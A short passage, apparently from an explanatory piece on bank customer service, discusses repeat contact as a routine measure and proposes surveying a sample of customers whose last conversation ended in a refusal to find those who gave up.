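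Repeat contact is probably the most useful routine measure, because a bank can calculate it for every customer. But it misses customers who never try again. To find them, a bank could contact a random sample of customers whose last conversation ended in a refusal and ask whether they still have the problem.
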